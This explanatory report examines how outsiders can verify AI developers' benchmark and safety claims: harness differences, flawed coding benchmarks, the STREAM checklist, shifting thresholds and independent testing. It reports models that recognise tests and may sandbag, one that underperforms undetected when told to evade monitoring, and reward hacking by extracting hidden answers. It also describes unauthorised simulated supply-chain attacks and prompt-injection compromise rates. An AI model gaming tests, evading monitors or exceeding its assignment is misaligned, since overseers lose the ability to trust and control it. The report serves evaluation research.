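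The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and, when the record of the game grows too long, condenses it into a summary, a step called compaction.

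OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained about five weeks earlier why the harness matters so much. It reported that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also began dropping the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With its reasoning retained and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. For Astra, memory mattered more than extra thinking. It scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none on the harness with OpenAI's features, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard one.

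Both scores are accurate because they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the other to see how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it. A customer who uses Astra with those features should care more about the 99.9%. Someone comparing Astra with a competitor tested only on the standard harness needs the 62.7%, which is clearly below the maximum. OpenAI's launch page also quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's page shows that this result also came from the harness with OpenAI's features.

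The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times as high.

A reader could discover the problem without running any tests. The software developer Simon Willison put OpenAI's figure next to the two on ARC Prize's page and noted the different harnesses. Repeating the test would be expensive, because ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, more than most newsrooms would spend to check one number. ARC Prize also used a semi-private set of games, so outsiders can practise on the public ones but cannot freely rerun the official test. It does publish replays for some models on the public games, which let outsiders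 see how a model played as well as how it scored. It released its analysis tools with *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Such differences are common, though ARC-AGI-3's owner documented this one unusually well. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect 'em all?* and found little clean evidence for comparing different companies' models. Even when two cards report the same benchmark, the companies may have used different subsets of the questions, tools or amounts of reasoning.

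### When the benchmark is wrong

An outsider may repeat a test exactly, get the same score as the developer, and still learn little if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, contains 500 real problems from open-source software. The model writes a fix for each problem, and the fix passes if it satisfies automated tests that the model cannot see.

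In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

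OpenAI deliberately audited problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, it amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no honest solution could pass those, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further gains could come partly from models having seen the answers in training, since OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions.

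OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. In SWE-Bench Pro, the errors could also raise scores, because some tests passed incomplete work. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones. An outsider who reran the benchmark would have used the same broken tasks and reproduced the error.

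### What stays inside the company

Many of the most important claims in a card rest on tests that outsiders can't repeat. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that Anthropic's description leaves unclear whether the questions ask for facts or for planning, and whether a good answer gives a summary or precise technical detail. A reader who sees the score therefore can't tell how hard it was to achieve.

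A developer may also test a version of the model that it never releases. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic disclosed that its biology tests used "helpful-only" variants, which are trained to help without the usual refusals. These are the right versions for measuring a dangerous ability, since refusals would hide what the model can do, but the company has to keep them private because they don't refuse dangerous requests.

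Training data is private too, but outsiders can sometimes find out part of what it contains. For its SWE-bench audit, OpenAI had one of its models question Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems. Given only one problem's identification number, Gemini produced its description and the exact fix. This is strong evidence that Google's training data included that problem, but it doesn't show what else the data included.

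Organisations with privileged access from a developer, such as METR, can check some of this material. Everyone else has to rely on the kinds of check in this table.

| Claim to check | What the check takes | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading alone** | | | |
| Date of publication | A dated page or saved copy | Google DeepMind's list, with "updated" dates | When the company finished its tests |
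| Consistency between documents | Two documents on related tests | A monitoring result in the Haiku 5.5 summary that the Opus 5.5 summary lacks | Why the company left it out |
| Agreement with the framework | The card and the framework | OpenAI's promise to report on each category of risk | Whether the tests were any good |
| Changes to the card | An earlier copy or a revision log | Caveats that OpenAI added to the Astra card | What prompted the change |
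| **Using the released model** | | | |
| Score on a public benchmark | The same version and settings, and money | Astra's two scores from ARC Prize | Whether the benchmark is sound |
| Observable behaviour | The model and a set of test situations | Gray Swan's reward hacking rates | Behaviour in other situations |
| **Private material** | | | |
| In-house test | The questions and the marking rules | Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons | Nearly everything except the reported score |
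| Elicitation effort | Prompts, tools and records of the runs | The "helpful-only" set-up that Anthropic disclosed | Whether more effort would have raised the score |
| Training data | The datasets | Answers that OpenAI drew out of competitors' models | Most of what the data contain |
| Unreleased version | The version itself | Anthropic's variants without the usual refusals | How it differs from the released model |

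### A standard for saying enough

Outsiders who can't repeat a test can still check whether the developer has described it well enough for them to judge it. STREAM is a checklist for this purpose. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and has 28 criteria in six groups.

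| Group | Criteria | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What result would suggest, or rule out, a dangerous ability? |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions does the test have? |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exactly which version of the model did the company test? |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score, and how many runs produced it? |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who were the people whose scores serve as a comparison? |
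| Interpretation of results | 5 | Did anyone involved disagree about what the results meant? |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, if people graded the test, the report has to explain how closely they agreed. If a model graded it, the report has to state whether anyone compared the model's grades with those of other graders.

If publishing a detail might help someone make a weapon, the standard lets the developer leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then don't have to rely only on the developer's account of what was left out.

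### What three reports from 2025 left out

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3 (16 April), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). For each report's chemical and biological benchmarks, they rated every applicable criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. For most tests, two of them worked separately, then all three met to settle disagreements. They then sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

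With the best practice from all three reports combined, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. Individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for one with long written answers about biological risks. Anthropic's best-scoring test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

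Developers could fix some of the gaps by copying each other. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google was the only one to give a margin of error for its score, but it left out the human scores that the other two supplied. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. Google had compared it only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not that it might match experts. The virology comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, though, because they took a harder version of the test.

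None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues discuss three of these in detail:

- **An example question.** Developers may worry that publishing one would help an attacker or let future models learn the answer. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out sensitive words, and point out that a single question gives away little of the test.
- **A full account of elicitation.** Without it, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or a half-hearted attempt to bring out its abilities. Companies may have commercial or security reasons for silence, in which case an independent body could look at the details and vouch for them.
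- **The evidence that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but did not explain how several results together would have led it to rate the model as more dangerous.

STREAM came out after the three companies had published their reports, so they were not ignoring a standard they knew about. They were also among the most open in the industry, and other developers had published too little to score. There is also reason for caution because some of the ratings are matters of judgement and all three assessors had helped to write STREAM.

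The scores are also well over a year old, and nobody appears to have published a similar assessment of the 2026 cards. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave some support for this in Anthropic's case, praising the "strong elicitation" in the company's tests of autonomous research and scheming. But the institute was not using STREAM, and those tests fall outside the subject STREAM covers.

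A high STREAM score would not show that a model is safe, or even that the tests were good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes another way of documenting tests, warns that developers may present complete paperwork as evidence of rigorous testing. STREAM also leaves out the safeguards on which the September cards rely heavily. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says the field has no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards work.

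### How much a score can tell

The format of a test can hide a difference between two models. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at this kind of laboratory work.

SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer and gets no credit for finding only some. When it later tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point improvement that did not show up in the easier format. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached the point where better models stop getting higher scores. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a reader who knew which format OpenAI had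 used, and that a harder one was possible, would have had reason to doubt that o3 had made no progress.

The number of questions matters as well, and a reader who knows it can estimate the uncertainty without any help from the developer. Suppose a model gets 20 questions right on a 33-question test like Anthropic's. (The 20 is invented for the example.) Its score is 20/33, or 61%. If the questions are a fair sample of all those the testers might have asked, the usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is

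1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 33) ≈ 0.17

or about 17 percentage points either way. The model's true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 78%. If the company had set its threshold for concern at 70%, a score of 61% would not show that the model was below it. Bringing the margin down to five points would take about 370 questions.

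## Do the published results support the safety conclusions?

Developers need an argument to connect even a precise score to a claim about danger. For several years they used a simple one, which Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described in January 2025: if a model can't do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores. A model that does badly on a biology quiz, for example, is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon.

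In full, the argument is that the model scored X on a test, so it lacks dangerous capability Y, so the company may release it. To accept this, a reader also has to accept four premises:

1. The test measures Y, or a skill that a model would need for Y.
2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. The company fixed the cut-off before it saw the score.
4. The model behaves outside the test as it did during it.

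The conclusion could still be true if the third premise is false, because a cut-off chosen afterwards might be in the right place. But a reader then can't tell whether the company chose the cut-off on its merits or to fit the result.

A model that lacks a skill Y requires can't do Y, so failing an easy test is good evidence of safety. Passing it is very little evidence either way, because the model may still lack other skills that Y requires. A model that aces the biology quiz, for example, could be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

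Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test of whether the model could reliably do programming work that takes a person several hours. The model solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, just below the cut-off of half, or 22.5. Anthropic had selected problems it considered valid, but an OpenAI audit that month found serious flaws in more than half of the hard SWE-bench problems it examined, so faulty tests may partly explain the model's score. The result had little practical effect because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to the cut-off.

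### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

The best-known criticism of how companies used test results to argue that their models were safe is *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which Zach Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Lab Watch in June 2025. He reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the models often seemed to do well on the tests, and the companies usually didn't explain why the results indicated safety.

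OpenAI's report on o3 gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI observed that scores on the first were approaching the maximum. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman thought the results seemed to suggest a dangerous ability and certainly didn't rule one out.

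OpenAI might have replied that its tests left out the physical work of making a weapon. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the companies' biology tests and found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests provide limited information. It still considered the risk plausible and thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stronger precautions. When the evidence cannot settle the question, a company's conclusion depends on its default assumption. Anthropic assumed that its model might be dangerous, whereas OpenAI assumed that o3 was not yet dangerous enough to reach its threshold, and did not explain why.

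Stein-Perlman found a different gap in Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic thought that the larger Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable. But a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman also doubted that the companies had elicited their models' full ability. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model scored 0.24 and its predecessor scored 0.21, but METR had earlier obtained a score of 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that this was because Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, though he allowed that there might be a good reason.

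Even the number of attempts can change a result dramatically. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. To see why this matters, take a task that a model solves one time in ten. If its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

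A user gets something closer to the 65% if they can easily recognise a good answer, and the 10% if they can't check the answers.

Stein-Perlman called his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked", because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that the second premise can fail badly, but not how often it does. Even when it fails, the safety conclusion may be right. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still thought Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's tests had given no good reason to believe so.

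### Clearer cut-offs, and one that moved

The Opus 4.6 card, published eight months later, addresses some of these complaints. Anthropic gives a cut-off for most of its tests of dangerous capabilities and explains roughly how it chose them. It used the harder format of the Virology Capabilities Test and compared the model's 48.3% with the experts' average of 22.1%. For many tests, it used the highest score from any saved version of the model, including versions without the usual refusals.

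Anthropic also disclosed how much elicitation mattered in one case. With Anthropic's standard tools, Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code run at best 190 times as fast as the original. With an experimental set-up, it reached 427 times. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about eight hours to make the code 200 times as fast and about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Someone who saw only the standard result would have equated the model's ability on this task with less than a working day of expert effort, rather than more than a working week.

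But Anthropic changed one of its cut-offs. In the test concerned, experts with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and Anthropic counted their critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, the company had said that an average below 4.5 among people using the model would be an important warning. For Opus 4.6, it lowered this to 1.8 after more analysis and consultation with experts, arguing that the new figure better reflects the obstacles people meet when they try to turn a complex protocol into laboratory work. A model can therefore give considerably more help before it triggers the warning.

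People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the model would have been on the safe side of either cut-off. Those using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fairly close to the old one. The averages are also hard to compare because participants had three days with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5. Those using Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4. Groups with more time made fewer critical failures, so the trials can't separate the effect of a better model from that of an extra day. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the differences.

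In another trial, Anthropic registered its criteria in advance and kept to them. It asked twenty molecular biologists to design new biological workflows, giving one group access to the model and the other only the internet. To conclude that the model had reached the level of concern, Anthropic required a significant difference between the groups and at least some fully successful participants. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but expert graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. The sample was small, but readers can see which result would have counted against the company's conclusion. None of the three 2025 reports in Reed and colleagues' assessment made that clear.

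### When the tests run out

Anthropic had more trouble assessing the model's ability to do AI research. Under its framework at the time, a model reached the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the tests for them to rule this out. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled it out, and the model scored 0.6124. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence, and based its decision mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff.

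In the survey, sixteen people judged whether better tools and three months of work could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The company then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

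The follow-up was reasonable because the answers conflicted, but it could only reduce the number of positive answers. Anthropic doesn't report asking the other eleven respondents whether they had misunderstood the question or wanted to reconsider. The survey also had no cut-off. Anthropic would have expected many more positive answers, across most kinds of work, if the model had reached the threshold, but it's unclear whether five out of sixteen would have counted as many.

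In his review *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reacted to the survey with "Yikes" and argued that Anthropic's formal procedures were breaking down, though he thought the release was probably right. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure among staff. Peter Wildeford also found the justification flimsy, but he credited Anthropic with publishing details that most companies would not. Without those details, nobody outside the company would have known about the original five.

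There is a good case for asking staff, because the threshold concerns weeks of collaborative work on unclear problems and most of the automated tests measured much shorter tasks. People who use the model every day also see failures that a fixed test misses. The staff said, for instance, that Opus 4.6 was poor at finding simple solutions and at revising its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic also points out that it already relies on expert judgement for biological risks. Such judgement would be more convincing if it came from people with no stake in the release who answered the same questions and used an agreed cut-off.

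The decision also had less effect than the criticism might suggest. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written argument that it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. Anthropic prepared that argument anyway because it was unsure of its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold.

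Later cards relied more on comparisons between models. In May 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable model, and it reasoned similarly about Sonnet 5 in June. It described Opus 5 as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research. This is sounder than the Sonnet 4 argument, because Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 below the threshold, whereas it had thought Opus 4 might be dangerous. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it was probably wrong about Opus 5 too. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* accepted the comparison but objected that the autonomy tests were still saturated.

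A long series of comparisons can also hide gradual change. When discussing one of its biology tests in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in which small steps disguise the crossing of a threshold. In September, Anthropic rated Opus 5.5's research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's safety framework had moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the third version as built on flexibility and a "strong argument", with periodic reports on the company's overall risks. An argument can include evidence that a fixed cut-off would leave out, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken its own rule, because they have to dispute the quality of the argument.

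### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

By September, Anthropic again had a research test that its models did not pass. Anthropic had estimated in advance what a model able to replace its staff would score, so Opus 5.5's 55.8% is better evidence than the February survey. But an unreleased Anthropic model, "Model 2", has the best score on what appears to be the same test. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists 62.8% for Model 2 and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The card for a released model may therefore understate how much AI could speed up work inside the company.

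Anthropic also argues that its internal measures don't show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". This wording excludes brief bursts of progress and speedups from extra staff or computing power. To apply this standard, Anthropic has to estimate how quickly it would have developed its models without AI. Outsiders can't repeat that calculation without the company's records.

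The claim may seem to conflict with the February survey, in which the median estimate of how much Opus 4.6 raised people's productivity was 100%, or double. Both can be true. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI doubles the speed of half the work. That half now takes 25 days and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes 75 days and moves only a third faster. In general, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

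1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

With *s* = 2, the overall pace doubles only if AI speeds up all the work. Some of it, such as waiting for a long training run to finish, may hardly speed up. The staff may also have overestimated their own gains.

METR (2026) examined whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research and whether Opus 5.5 would do so. It had ten business days of access for its capability tests, which used five tasks. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so its findings, though consistent with Anthropic's, do not confirm the claim about a doubling.

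Measuring the pace of research is still better than asking whether a model could replace a junior employee. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February argument for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A company could reach that point while still employing all its researchers.

### Models that recognise a test

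The last premise, that a model behaves in use as it did in the test, has become harder to defend as models get better at recognising evaluations. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and its capability scores would then be too low. It might also be more careful about harmful requests than it would be with a real customer, which would make its alignment results too good.

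Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than Opus 4.5, which counts as an improvement on this measure. However, in passages quoted in the second part of Mowshowitz's Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic qualifies that result, saying that other analysis suggested the model could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. Fewer remarks could therefore mean that a model notices fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less.

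Anthropic also suppressed patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognising a test, then reran its behavioural tests. Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results changed little. These results are consistent with two explanations. One is that the model behaves better when it believes it is being watched, in which case the ordinary tests overstated its safety. The other, suggested by Anthropic, is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, and that it would do this with real users too.

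Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate failure. Researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit case. The company admitted that this kind of check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the tested model never mentions. OpenAI had reason for similar doubt in September, when it found that Astra could underperform undetected if told to evade monitoring.

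A misaligned model could also affect its results by altering the test. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company did not believe this posed a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. It based that finding partly on evaluations, so the reassurance is partly circular.

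Companies can make tests more realistic. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledged that its testing still had limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. For example, the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of alignment risk showed it something about its models' behaviour that its planned alignment tests had not.

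### What developers concede, and what they withhold

Anthropic has acknowledged the weakness of such tests since at least 2023, when it wrote in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* that many existing sets of evaluations were limited as indicators of either capability or safety. On 13 November 2026, it published a paper on how to build better ones. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company wrote, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

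The paper warns against relying on refusal rates, because a model that refused every question about suicide would fail people who needed help. Judging questions one at a time can also mislead. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a well-off partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, so Anthropic judges the whole conversation and fails the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

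Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts, because an AI grader may prefer longer answers or models from its own company. Developers should define what they want to measure before they test, and report how uncertain the results are. Most of the advice concerns how models behave, so it would improve the chapters on refusals and misuse more than those on dangerous capabilities. But the advice to define the question first does apply to the February survey, which failed to do so.

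Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises outside researchers to use at least 100 items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simpler tests. Anthropic's own set of questions on biological weapons for Claude Opus 4 had only 33. The comparison is a little harsh, because good questions on weapons are harder to write than questions on wellbeing and more dangerous to share.

That danger is the developers' strongest reason for withholding details. SecureBio wrote one set of questions for Anthropic about engineering harmless organisms, which avoids most of the problem, but Anthropic found it unclear what score should cause concern. Governments also restrict information about who might try to build a weapon and what help they would need, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for its uncertainty about the biological threshold. In the same card, Anthropic described a week of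 biological testing with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation but reported no results.

Anthropic gave a reviewer, METR, a version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that included five passages it had removed from the public version (METR, 2026).

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving out the reasoning. OpenAI could have explained why expert-level scores did not make o3 dangerous without publishing any test questions. Stein-Perlman accepted that better elicitation and real accountability would be costly, but thought companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

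## What do independent testers add?

A developer with a good reason to keep information secret can still show it to an outsider, as Anthropic did when it gave METR the passages it had cut from its report on Opus 4.6. The benefit to the public depends on who reports the results and what the outsider examines. An outside organisation may test a model and leave the developer to summarise the results in its system card, or it may publish them itself. It may also test the public product without the developer's help, or examine the company's internal evidence as a financial auditor examines accounts.

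| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls publication | What the tester can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer summarises the tests in its card | The developer, if it hires a security firm; taxpayers, if the tester is a government institute | The developer | Often an unreleased model, sometimes with filters switched off |
| The tester publishes its own results | Donors or taxpayers, while the developer supplies free access | The tester, sometimes after the developer has approved the text | Often an unreleased model, sometimes with its written reasoning |
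| The tester uses the public product | The tester | The tester | The same as any customer |
| The tester audits internal evidence | Donors, or the developer itself | Whoever the contract names; some developers can only black out certain details | Internal documents, staff and unreleased models |

### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI summarised the results in its 3 September system card. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a minority of cases, Astra acted outside its assignment even when the testers had made the limits explicit. Some of these actions were simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on.

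AISI published its own account on 28 September, reporting that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Customers use Astra with those filters on, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often they would see such attacks.

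OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Sol often attacking an off-limits target and Astra never doing so. Both results can be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to break the rules. But AISI's result suggests that Astra's restraint in OpenAI's test did not carry over to other situations.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted these outside findings, although the card included them. The announcement did include Astra's 0% on OpenAI's own test, so someone who read only that would have got a much more flattering picture of the model.

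Outside testing has its own risks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. During a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models. Developers therefore have both safety and commercial reasons to care how outsiders handle their models.

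### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published the results of a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

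Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited, and in one case it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
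|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

How testers count cheating can substantially change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% (3/10) if cheating counts as failure, 70% (7/10) if it counts as success and 50% (3/6) if the four cheating runs are excluded. The same ten attempts could therefore put the time horizon below, above or exactly at the length of these tasks, respectively.

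Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. When METR discarded these runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the estimate became extremely uncertain.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent assessment depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

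METR and OpenAI also assessed Sol against different thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks after METR's findings, placed Sol below the High threshold. METR said only that it did not believe Sol met the Critical threshold, the level above High. Its finding is compatible with OpenAI's rating but does not confirm it.

METR was unusually open about its terms. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and written answers to questions about risk. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies supply access and free use of their models. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR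 says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to interpret the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Testing the product that customers use

A tester that needs nothing from the developer avoids such agreements. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Its main advantage over system cards is that each benchmark gives models from different companies the same test. Its figures for reward hacking and prompt injection vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

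These rates describe a persistent attacker. If every attack had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵

Nemotron's 94.3% implies a *p* of about 17%, or roughly one attack in six. For Gemini 4 Argon, *p* would be about one in 650.

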